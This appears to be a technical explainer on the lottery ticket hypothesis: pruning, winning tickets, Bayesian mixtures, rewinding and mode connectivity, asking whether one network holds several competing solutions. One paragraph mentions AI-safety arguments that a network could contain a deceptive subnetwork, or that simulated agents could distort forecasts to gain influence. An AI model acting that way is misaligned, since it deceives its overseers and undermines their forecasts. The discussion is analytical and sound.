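# Lottery Tickets and Sparse Subnetworks: Does One Neural Network Hold Several Competing Solutions?

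## What it means for one network to hold several hypotheses

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. After training sets the weights, engineers can often delete more than 90% of them without hurting the network's accuracy. The remaining weights form a subnetwork. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) reported that some subnetworks, which they named winning tickets, train as well alone as the whole network does. Later researchers found subnetworks that perform a task before any training.

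These findings could mean that a large network starts out with many competing solutions and that training selects among them. A comment under *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, an essay on AI safety, gives the strongest version of this view, the "ensemble learning hypothesis", which holds that big networks work as a large ensemble of hypotheses and that learning sorts through them to find a good one. But a network might instead contain a single solution, repeated so many times that almost any large enough part of the network works. Both readings predict many working subnetworks, so telling them apart requires a careful definition of "hypothesis".

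### Weights, training and masks

A network arranges its units, or neurons, in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A small network that Frankle and Carbin trained to recognize handwritten digits has layers of 300, 100 and 10 neurons and about 266,000 weights. Training starts from random initialization, in which each weight gets a random value from a bell curve centered on zero.

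The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers it in steps. Each step calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants use a small random batch of examples for each step. Training the digit network took 50,000 steps, with 60 images in each batch.

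Ordinary training with SGD produces one setting of the weights. *MCMC* (2025) contrasts this with Bayesian sampling, which draws many settings in proportion to how plausible they are given the data. SGD doesn't keep a list of scored hypotheses, so if a trained network holds several, they are all in that one setting, unlabelled.

Pruning deletes weights by setting them to zero. The most common method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. The rationale, according to *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024), is that a large weight indicates a strong connection, which is probably important. Removing many weights at once can noticeably reduce accuracy, but according to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), some retraining afterwards often makes the results comparable to those of more sophisticated methods.

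A mask records which weights go and which stay, as a list of zeros and ones. Take four weights, 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.01. The mask 1, 0, 1, 0 turns them into 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0. If θ stands for all the weights and m for the mask, the subnetwork computes f(x; m ⊙ θ), where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, here 50%. (Frankle and Carbin report the share that remains, so their 21% is a sparsity of 79%.)

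A network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, which for the small digit-recognition network is a number with about 80,000 digits. With so many subnetworks, it would be surprising if none of them worked. Finding many that work is therefore only weak evidence that the network holds several hypotheses until someone checks what they compute.

### A Bayesian mixture

In statistics a hypothesis can be any rule that gives a probability to each possible observation. A Bayesian mixture averages several such rules:

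p(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x)

Here pᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to the observation x, and wᵢ is that hypothesis's share in the average. These shares are positive and sum to one. They have nothing to do with the weights of a network, so "mixture weight" is the safer name for them. Their starting values are the prior. After each observation, every mixture weight is multiplied by the probability its hypothesis gave to what happened, and then all are divided by their total so that they again sum to one:

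wᵢ ← wᵢ pᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(x)

Sterkenburg (2026) gives the definition and the updating rule in this form in *Solomonoff Induction*. Ryabko (2020) points out in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* that updating shifts weight towards the rules under which the past was more likely and away from the others.

Suppose a machine prints a 0 or a 1 every second, and so far it has printed only 1s. Hypothesis A gives each 1 a probability of 0.9, and hypothesis B gives it 0.6. A starts with a mixture weight of 0.01 and B with 0.99.

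| 1s seen so far | Mixture weight of A | Mixture weight of B | Mixture's probability for another 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.603 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.929 | 0.621 |
| 11 | 0.466 | 0.534 | 0.740 |
| 12 | 0.567 | 0.433 | 0.770 |
| 20 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.891 |

The ratio of A's mixture weight to B's starts at 1 to 99, and each observed 1 multiplies it by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Eleven 1s multiply the ratio by about 86.5 and twelve by about 129.7, so A's weight overtakes B's at the twelfth observation. A single 0 would have offset more than three of these steps, because A gave that outcome a probability of 0.1 and B gave it 0.4. The mixture learns only by changing the mixture weights. A and B stay fixed, so A's forecast is 0.9 at both the first second and the twentieth.

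The low starting weight can add only a limited amount to the mixture's error. Sterkenburg measures error by log loss, the sum of −log of the probabilities given to what happened, and proves that a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log wᵢ, where wᵢ is that hypothesis's starting weight. For A, this limit is log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, however long the machine runs.

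Solomonoff induction is the extreme case, a mixture over all computer programs that gives shorter ones larger prior weights. No computer can carry it out, but theorists use it as an ideal of prediction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that this ideal has a dangerous side because some of the programs would simulate worlds containing agents, who could predict accurately to gain influence and then distort a forecast that matters. Such arguments apply to neural networks only if the networks resemble these mixtures. The related claim that a network may contain a deceptive subnetwork from the start relies on the same assumption. If a network instead holds many copies of one solution, it has no minority hypothesis that could gain weight.

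Theorists disagree about the resemblance between neural networks and Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, see evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it. Part of their case is a theorem that, in wide networks, functions a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings. They leave open whether this preference extends to short programs in general. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison means much, because any working predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of reference computer and time limit. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that using more computation on a fixed training objective improves the fit to that objective but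 does not introduce a mixture over programs.

A network's outputs could exactly match those of a mixture of hypotheses even if the network contained no separate hypotheses. For example, after k 1s in n trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another 1 at (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 13/14 after twelve 1s in a row. Ryabko notes that a Bayesian mixture over every possible bias of a coin, all equally likely at the start, gives exactly the same forecast. Yet a program that applies the rule needs only two counters and a division, and no part of it represents any particular bias.

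### Ten neurons and one function

Suppose a network's output is the sum of ten neurons, each of which computes a tenth of the same function f. Deleting any five leaves an output of f/2, and doubling that recovers f. There are 252 ways to choose five neurons out of ten, so the network contains 252 five-neuron subnetworks that work, but it holds only one hypothesis because they all compute the same function.

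Treating the 252 subnetworks as a mixture would not help. They all compute f, so averaging them with any mixture weights that sum to one also gives f, and the mixture weights can't be inferred from the output. Observations can't change the mixture weights either. All 252 subnetworks give an observation the same probability, so the updating rule multiplies every mixture weight by the same number, which cancels when the mixture weights are rescaled to sum to one.

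Real networks can resemble this toy example. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, kept random "chunks" of neurons from the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers, switched off the rest of the layer and measured accuracy without retraining. In a network with 512 neurons in that layer, trained to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, chunks of more than about 50 neurons still classified the training images almost perfectly. For CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two standard collections of small photographs, the thresholds were about 100 neurons out of 512 and 200 out of 1,024. Above the threshold, a linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activity from a chunk almost exactly, and the small remaining errors looked like independent noise. The gap between the test error and its floor shrank in proportion to one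 over the square root of the chunk's size, as the error of an average does when one repeats a measurement. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) likewise found that sufficiently large random subsets of a layer represent images in very similar ways.

These classifiers do average over many chunks, which improves their predictions by cancelling noise, but no chunk has to lose influence to another for that to happen. Doimo and colleagues saw the effect only in networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and only once the training error had reached zero, so width alone does not produce it. Their chunks are also groups of neurons in one layer, whereas the masks in lottery ticket research usually remove single weights throughout the network. Redundancy among chunks therefore doesn't guarantee redundancy among the subnetworks that those masks leave.

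In one sense, copies do count as prior weight. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* points out that exponentially more equivalent programs implement a simpler hypothesis, and suggests that a network's weight settings act like programs. If so, training will tend to find functions that many settings express. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* For each combination of network and dataset, they trained the network between 10,000 and a million times from fresh random weights, each time until it fitted the training set perfectly. They identified each function by the labels it gave to a set of test items, and counted how often training reached it. They then estimated how often random weights that fitted the training data would express the same function. The two frequencies agreed closely.

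That result makes training look Bayesian, but the probabilities are spread across separate training runs. Suppose training worked this way on the machine that prints 1s, after it had printed twelve. About 57 runs in a hundred would end with A and forecast 0.9, and about 43 would end with B and forecast 0.6. A mixture of A and B would forecast 0.77, but no single run would. Mingard and colleagues' evidence concerns which solution a network ends up with, and it is compatible with every trained network holding exactly one.

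### Four tests

The two examples, one with A and B and the other with the ten neurons, suggest what to look for in an experiment on subnetworks.

1. **Do the candidates compute different functions?** Equal accuracy does not settle this, since two subnetworks can be right 95% of the time on the same items or on partly different ones. The comparison has to go item by item, and preferably include inputs unlike the training data, where different solutions have the most room to disagree. The ten-neuron network fails here.

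2. **Does each predict by itself before training selects it?** A and B issue forecasts from the first second. A subnetwork that works alone at the end of training may have been useless at the beginning, in which case training built it and did not choose it from among finished candidates.

3. **Does the output combine them with identifiable weights?** From the forecast of 0.77 one can work back to A's share, because A and B are known and differ: (0.77 − 0.6)/0.3 is about 0.57. In a network, someone would have to find the components first and then show that the output is their weighted average.

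4. **Do those weights shift with relative success while the candidates stay fixed?** This is the hardest to show in a network, because gradient descent normally changes all the weights at once. A subnetwork whose influence grows during training may simply be getting better at the task. That is ordinary learning, and a Bayesian mixture has no counterpart to it.

Behavior alone can provide evidence about mixture weights and how they change. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on a mixture of tasks and used two idealized predictors to describe the models' behavior. One predictor covers only the tasks seen in training, and the other covers the whole range of tasks from which those were drawn. The paper models the trained network's output as a weighted average of the two, with weights that change over training according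 to how well each predictor explains the data and how complex it is. A mixture would produce this pattern, but as with Laplace's rule, a good fit to behavior doesn't establish that either predictor exists as a separable part of the network, or that it was there before training began.

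## The original lottery ticket experiments

Pruning a trained network was a familiar technique by 2018, but when researchers retrained the pruned network from new random weights, it usually ended up less accurate than the original dense network. Frankle and Carbin instead reset each surviving weight to the value it had held before training. On small image classifiers, the sparse network then learned as well as the dense one, and often better.

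### What the hypothesis claims

The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match its accuracy when trained alone, in at most the same number of steps. The formal version compares two training runs. Let θ₀ stand for the starting weights. In the first run, the dense network f(x; θ₀) reaches its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held out from training) at step j, with test accuracy a. In the second, the subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ θ₀) trains on the same data with its mask m fixed, and reaches its own lowest validation loss at step j′ with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis predicts that some mask exists for which

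j′ ≤ j,  a′ ≥ a  and  ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ| is the number of weights in the dense network. A subnetwork that meets all three conditions is a winning ticket.

The hypothesis is only that at least one such mask exists. It leaves open how many there are, whether the subnetworks they select would learn different functions, and what happens to those subnetworks while the dense network trains. It could hold whether the network contained many copies of one solution or several competing solutions.

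### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin's method for finding tickets, iterative magnitude pruning, goes as follows:

1. Give a dense network random weights θ₀ and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. Remove a set percentage of the remaining weights, taking those now closest to zero, and record the removals in the mask.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved value in θ₀.
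5. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller network until it is small enough.

Pruning in a single large cut also finds tickets, and it requires only one run of dense training. Pruning in many small cuts takes far more training, since fifteen rounds require fifteen training runs, but it finds smaller tickets.

If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, the fraction left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ, or about half after three rounds and a little over a tenth after ten. The first experiments used LeNet, a small digit-recognition network, and the MNIST dataset. Frankle and Carbin pruned LeNet's tiny output layer at half the usual rate, so slightly more than 0.8ⁿ of the weights remained. They measured learning speed by the step at which validation loss was lowest.

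| Rounds | Weights left (approx.) | Share left | Learning speed | Test accuracy at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 266,000 | 100% | dense baseline | dense baseline |
| 3 | 136,500 | 51.3% | faster than dense | higher than dense |
| 7 | 56,100 | 21.1% | fastest, 38% fewer steps | higher than dense |
| 9 | 36,000 | 13.5% | faster than dense | highest, over 0.3 points above dense |
| 15 | 9,500 | 3.6% | about the same as dense | about the same as dense |

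By the end of training, the dense network and nearly all the tickets classified every training image correctly, but the tickets were up to 0.35 percentage points more accurate on the test images. The tickets therefore generalized slightly better, as well as learning faster.

The effect was larger on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. Frankle and Carbin used three networks on this dataset, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, which have two, four and six convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image.

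| Network | Weights | Fastest ticket | Most accurate ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times as fast (8.8% left) | 3.4 points above dense (4.6% left) |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times as fast (9.2% left) | 3.5 points above dense (11.1% left) |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times as fast (15.1% left) | 3.3 points above dense (26.4% left) |

All three networks stayed above their dense accuracy until only about 2% of the weights remained.

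### The same mask with fresh weights

A sparse network might do well only because pruning found a good arrangement of connections. To test this, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new starting weights from the original random distribution. They did this three times for each of five tickets at every size.

The LeNet networks with redrawn initial weights learned more slowly as more weights were pruned, whereas the tickets at first learned faster. With 21% of the weights left, a ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as its redrawn versions and was half a percentage point more accurate. The redrawn networks fell below the dense network's accuracy at 21%, and the tickets only at 2.9%. Redrawing the weights did less harm in Conv-2 and Conv-4. At moderate sparsity, the accuracy of their redrawn versions held steady or even improved, so the mask alone may have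 helped in those networks.

A ticket's accuracy depends on which starting value each connection has, not just on the overall distribution of those values. In most of LeNet's layers, the surviving weights had tended to start further from zero than the rest. But when Frankle and Carbin drew new values from the ticket's own pool of starting values, layer by layer, the result was little better than an ordinary fresh draw. The values did not have to match the originals exactly, since adding random noise half as large as the usual spread of starting weights barely changed a ticket's accuracy. Even with noise three times that spread, tickets still beat the networks with redrawn values.

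The mask itself contains some information, much of it about how many weights each layer keeps. In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) gave sparse networks new random weights and also shuffled their masks. Shuffling within each layer hurt performance somewhat on CIFAR-10, but shuffling across all layers, which also changes how many weights each layer keeps, hurt it far more. They therefore objected to the original control, which redrew the weights but kept the mask, because the mask retains some information from training. Randomizing the mask too would better approximate a small network trained from scratch.

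*Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why a mask fails with fresh weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. Two networks with different starting weights can therefore learn similar features in different positions, and a mask made for one will cut the wrong connections in the other. Adnan and colleagues trained two dense networks, paired the neurons that responded most alike, and rearranged the first network's mask to match the second.

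They tested this at 90% sparsity with ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, starting all the sparse runs from weights saved early in training. On CIFAR-10, the ticket with its own weights reached 91.15% accuracy. The second network reached 88.68% with the original mask and 89.38% with the rearranged one. On CIFAR-100, a wider version of the network reached 75.35%, 71.05% and 72.48%, respectively. Rearranging the mask recovered roughly 30% of the gap. The true share may be larger, because the pairing of neurons is only approximate and works better in wider networks.

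A mask and its starting weights belong together, at least partly because the mask is a list of positions, and the role each position takes on in training depends on the starting weights. If the weights are redrawn, the network may contain an equally good ticket at other positions. The control's failure is therefore poor evidence that the original ticket was a rare solution among many different ones.

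The signs of the starting values may account for much of their contribution. In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) applied a mask and a sign for each surviving weight to newly randomized networks, then trained them to nearly the dense network's accuracy. But they took the signs from an already trained sparse network, so the signs carried over part of what that network had learned.

### The conjecture about dense training

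Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that SGD "seeks out and trains" a well-initialized subnetwork, and that larger networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. This is the part of their paper that most resembles the idea of hypotheses competing inside one model, but they called the conjecture untested.

The method finds a ticket only after dense training has finished, by ranking the final weights by size and keeping the largest. Some weights will always be the largest, so their size does not show whether they outcompeted the others, grew with their help, or became large for some other reason. The procedure yields one mask per run. It does not track rival subnetworks through dense training, compare what they compute, or measure how much each contributes to the output.

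Frankle and Carbin found that, during dense training, the weights that later made up a LeNet ticket moved further than the other weights. If the ticket had been a nearly finished solution waiting to be selected, its weights would probably have moved less. Pruning by size favors weights that have grown, which may explain some of the difference. The movement also makes the ticket unlike the predictors in a Bayesian mixture, which stay fixed.

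Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made the other measurement in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained LeNet tickets, which kept about 11% of the weights, in isolation and compared their final weights with those the same connections reached inside the dense network. The angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors, was 53° on average. For randomly chosen subnetworks it was 84°, close to the 90° between unrelated vectors. When the same ticket was trained twice on differently ordered data, the two results were 23° apart.

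Dense training therefore moves a ticket's weights part of the way towards the values they would reach if the ticket were trained alone, as the conjecture would suggest. But the rest of the network changes their final values considerably more than reshuffling the data does, so the ticket seems to develop as part of the dense network.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studies very small networks that compute logical formulas, where researchers can identify the pattern of weights, or code, that represents each clause. It describes a ticket as a set of positions close to the codes that the network eventually uses, with enough freedom left for sparse training to rebuild those codes. On this account, the starting weights favor some positions over others, as the lottery picture suggests, but training still has to construct the solution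 there.

### Learning rate and scale

The first challenge came within the year, when Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) reported in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* that pruned networks generally trained just as well from fresh random weights. Most of their experiments used structured pruning, which removes whole filters or larger blocks instead of single weights, but they also repeated the lottery ticket comparison directly. The outcome of that comparison depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Frankle and Carbin had mostly used the Adam optimizer with low learning rates. Liu and colleagues used SGD with a starting rate of either 0.01 or 0.1, theląusual choice for these networks.

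The table gives their CIFAR-10 test accuracies after a single cut that removed individual weights.

| Network | Learning rate | Dense | Sparsity | Original starting weights | Fresh weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.76% | 80% | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.76% | 95% | 93.18% | 93.05% |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.69% | 80% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.69% | 95% | 92.58% | 91.83% |
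| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.48% | 80% | 91.83% | 91.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.48% | 95% | 88.75% | 88.59% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.06% | 80% | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.06% | 95% | 87.76% | 87.20% |

At the high learning rate, the original weights raised accuracy by at most 0.16 points, which is within the variation between runs. At the low rate, they raised it by 0.56 to 1.21 points. But the low rate also made the dense networks less accurate, so at 95% sparsity a VGG-16 trained from fresh weights at the high rate beat one trained from its original weights at the low rate. When Liu and colleagues removed whole filters instead, the original weights did not help at either rate.

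Frankle and Carbin had seen the same sensitivity. On VGG-19, a 19-layer network with 20 million weights, they found no winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.1. They found tickets after adding warmup, which raises the rate gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps. With warmup, the sparse networks were more accurate than the dense network with as few as 1.5% of its weights. On ResNet-18, a smaller network with a different design, they found tickets with warmup at 0.03 but none at 0.1.

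Sparsity accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. In Frankle and colleagues' later comparison, which used warmup, VGG-19 networks with newly drawn starting weights matched the dense network up to 80% sparsity, as Liu and colleagues had found. Beyond that their accuracy fell steadily, while tickets with their original starting weights matched the dense network until 99% sparsity. VGG-19 is very large, so a fifth of it may have enough capacity for almost any starting weights to work. ResNet-18 has about 75 times fewer weights, and its networks with newly drawn starting weights lost accuracy at much lower sparsity.

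The lottery metaphor fits poorly where fresh random weights work as well as the original ones, because training then does not depend on finding special starting values. The strongest evidence that lucky starting values matter comes from extremely sparse networks, which have few connections left to make up for a bad draw.

Larger tasks were harder still. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tested the claim on two of them in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*. The first was classifying ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with the 50-layer ResNet-50. The second was translating English to German with a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Their dense baselines reached 76.69% accuracy on ImageNet and 27.29 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

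They made masks at sparsities from 50% to 98% by pruning gradually during training, then reset the surviving weights to their starting values and trained again. For the Transformer, they used five masks at each sparsity and five runs per mask. Retraining never matched the network pruned during training, and the gap grew with sparsity. Training from new random weights did no better, even with twice as many steps.

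Lack of capacity can't explain the result, at least for ResNet-50. Gale and colleagues' best network at 80% sparsity reached 76.52% accuracy, almost as high as the dense network, when they pruned it during a somewhat longer training run. A good sparse network of that size therefore existed, but training from the original starting weights did not reach one. Gale and colleagues blamed the failure on the scale of the models and the difficulty of the tasks. Morcos and colleagues replied that the tests had left out repeated rounds of pruning and rewinding, which resets weights to their values from shortly after training began.

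Frankle and colleagues confirmed the failure on ImageNet even with repeated rounds of pruning. When they reset ResNet-50 to its starting weights, it lost accuracy at every level of pruning and did no better than with new random weights. With rewinding, they could remove 80% of the weights without losing accuracy, but that result concerns a network that has already had some dense training. These results don't refute the 2018 claim, as Frankle and colleagues noted, because suitable subnetworks might be present at the start even if iterative magnitude pruning can't find them.

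### Tickets that work on other datasets

Morcos and colleagues tested whether tickets found on one image dataset could be trained successfully on another. If a ticket were a ready-made solution to one task, it should be of little use on a different one. They used six datasets, ranging from small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN) to ImageNet and Places365, a large set of scenes. They pruned two networks, VGG19 and ResNet50, for 30 rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time, which left about a thousandth of the original weights. They rewound the weights to their values after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) for the smaller datasets and after three for the two largest.

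Tickets from ImageNet and Places365 did well on every dataset, often nearly as well as tickets found on that dataset. Tickets from smaller datasets transferred less well. The number of classes also mattered. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 tickets transferred better, even to simple tasks such as recognizing house numbers. VGG19 tickets also worked when Morcos and colleagues switched optimizers from SGD to Adam or from Adam to SGD, although tickets found with SGD did worse than random ones under Adam when pruning was light.

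Most transferred tickets did slightly worse than tickets found on the target dataset, so some of a ticket's advantage was specific to the dataset it came from. All six tasks were image classification, and a ticket could be used only in the network architecture it came from. Morcos and colleagues rewound the weights to their values from early in ordinary training, so that early training on images may also partly explain why the tickets transferred.

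Even so, the results fit poorly with the idea that a ticket is a single hypothesis about the data that is complete from the start. The collections have different numbers of classes, so for many transfers Morcos and colleagues had to replace the network's final layer, which names the classes, with random weights. In those cases, the ticket could not have held a finished rule for sorting the new images. The part that carried over was closer to a good starting point for learning about images in general, from which training could reach quite different solutions.

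### Where the hypothesis stands

The experiments on small networks have held up, but the general claim about starting weights remains unproven for larger ones. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) notes that nobody has shown such subnetworks to exist in general at random initialization, although researchers have repeatedly found them after a short period of dense training. Three years later, *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) still called it an open problem to find accurate tickets efficiently near the start of training, and proposed a search method of its own. Oh and colleagues are stricter about the definition. For them, a sparse network that begins from partly trained weights is not a winning ticket at all. (Masks that make an untrained network perform a task belong to a separate line of work on supermasks.)

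Researchers are also still studying what sets a ticket apart. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) investigates this in two families of convolutional networks and a vision transformer by comparing tickets with versions whose weights or masks are randomized.

A recent result with language models reverses the original emphasis on a special subnetwork. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) took models already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, changing only a random 1% of the weights. Across 20 random choices of weights, nearly all the models did at least as well as one in which every weight could change. Any two choices shared only about 1% of their trainable weights. Performance dropped sharply when only about 0.01% of the weights could change.

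Adewuyi and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. In one of their models, which has 490 million weights, they estimate that the training signal has only about 44 important directions, so a random selection of weights can produce nearly any change that matters. If so, the "tickets" are different ways of making the same adjustment. But they aren't subnetworks in the 2018 sense, because the other 99% of the weights remain in use. All 20 models share nearly everything they learned beforehand, and similar scores do not establish that they give the same answers.

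## Whether different tickets are different solutions

One set of starting weights can lead to many different masks. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) fixed a network's starting weights and ran the whole cycle of training and pruning five times, varying only the randomness in training, such as the order of the data. They did this for five sets of starting weights, using a small convolutional network on two image datasets and a ResNet18 on one. The five masks from each set of starting weights overlapped about as much as random masks would.

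They also checked whether the tickets were a single network with its neurons in a different order, in which case the outputs would be identical. No two tickets gave identical outputs, but this test is easy to pass because even two training runs of a single ticket rarely end with exactly equal weights. The small network had also begun to lose accuracy at the sparsities they compared, so some of its subnetworks were not winning tickets in the strict sense. Other researchers have used finer tests, comparing trained networks' predictions image by image and measuring the error of networks whose weights lie between those of two trained networks.

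### Linear mode connectivity

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, investigated how early in training a network's final solution becomes settled. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on differently ordered data. They then mixed the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions and measured the error E of each mixture, meaning the share of images it misclassified. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its ends:

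B(W₁, W₂) = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

Here α runs from 0 to 1. If the copies misclassify 8% and 10% of the images and the worst mixture misclassifies 50%, the barrier is 41 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures and treated a barrier below 2 points as no barrier. Two networks without a barrier between them are called linearly mode connected. A network is stable at step k if copies made at that step are linearly mode connected after training.

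Averaging weights is much riskier than averaging predictions. The averaged network works only if the weights in each position have compatible functions in both copies. A rise in error along the straight line between the copies doesn't prove that they lie in separate low-error regions, since earlier studies found curved paths of low error between independently trained networks.

When Frankle and colleagues made the copies at step 0, the error along the line between the copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing in every network except LeNet, where it rose by less than a percentage point. All the networks were stable when copied later in training.

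| Network | Dataset | Dense network becomes stable | Pruned network becomes stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | from the start | from the start |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

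Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have produced this pattern by itself. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run regardless of k, and the barriers were practically the same as before.

### When rewinding works

The last column of the table helps explain why iterative magnitude pruning fails on larger networks unless it uses rewinding. Frankle and colleagues first reset the surviving weights to their starting values, at sparsities close to the highest that pruning could reach without losing accuracy. The tickets of LeNet, and those of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 trained with a low learning rate or warmup, were stable and came within 0.2 percentage points of the dense networks' accuracy. With standard settings, the pruned ResNet-20, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 were unstable and fell 2.4 to 3.2 points short.

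They then rewound the weights to later and later steps. The four failing subnetworks became stable, and at about the same step they reached the dense network's accuracy. Subnetworks with random masks or redrawn weights did neither, except in LeNet, where the barrier stayed small.

The link between stability and accuracy holds only for a range of sparsities. ResNet-20 subnetworks became stable and accurate at about the same rewinding step when they kept between 51.2% and 13.4% of the weights. With more than 80% left, even random masks worked, and with less than 13.4% left, no rewinding step that Frankle and colleagues tried restored full accuracy. The evidence is also correlational, so it does not establish that stability causes accuracy.

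The pruned ResNet-50 became stable at epoch 5 and the dense network at epoch 18. Between those epochs, a change in the order of the data could still lead the dense network, but not the subnetwork, to an unconnected solution. The mask comes from the end of a training run, so it may already have excluded most of the solutions the dense network could still reach. If so, studying a rewound ticket is a poor way to find competing solutions.

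### Tickets relearn the solution they came from

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, compared trained tickets with the pruned networks that supplied their masks. They first ruled out the possibility that tickets succeed because larger gradients speed up their training. Early in training, tickets had gradients as weak as those of other sparse networks, yet they learned much faster.

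The tickets' starting weights mattered more. In a LeNet5 digit classifier at 95% sparsity, these weights were at an average distance of 13.6 from the pruned solution, compared with 17.5 for random weights with the same mask. After training, the tickets were more than three times as close to the pruned solution as the randomly started networks. In a ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity, where the tickets started from weights saved early in training, they ended more than five times as close. In both cases, the straight line from the trained ticket to the pruned solution had no barrier, while the line from a randomly started network did.

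Evci and colleagues also counted how often networks gave different answers. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with five networks of each kind. An ensemble combines the predictions of all five.

| Networks compared | Average accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Images on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket, trained five times | 75.73% | 76.27% | 8.9% |
| Same mask, random starting weights | 71.16% | 74.05% | 20.4% |
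| Five separately trained and pruned networks | 75.65% | 77.80% | 16.2% |

A trained ticket also disagreed with the pruned network it came from on just 9.4% of the images. Sharing a mask and starting weights does not guarantee such agreement. When Evci and colleagues repeatedly trained LeNet5 from one set of random weights under a fixed mask, the runs disagreed on 3.2% of the digits, compared with 0.4% for runs of the ticket. They concluded that a ticket succeeds by relearning the pruned solution. On this view, tickets work on other datasets because, like ordinary trained networks, they carry over the results of earlier training.

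The separately pruned networks are the better test of whether a task has several solutions. They disagreed on 16.2% of the images, but runs of one ticket disagreed on 8.9% even though they ended in one connected region. Over half of the disagreement between the separate networks might be ordinary variation between runs. The separate networks also shared many of their mistakes. If two classifiers with 75.65% accuracy made their errors independently, exactly one would be right on about 37% of the images, which is more than twice the 16.2% on which these networks disagreed. Some images are harder than others, so even networks that used different rules would share mistakes.

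### The mask as a pointer to a low-error region

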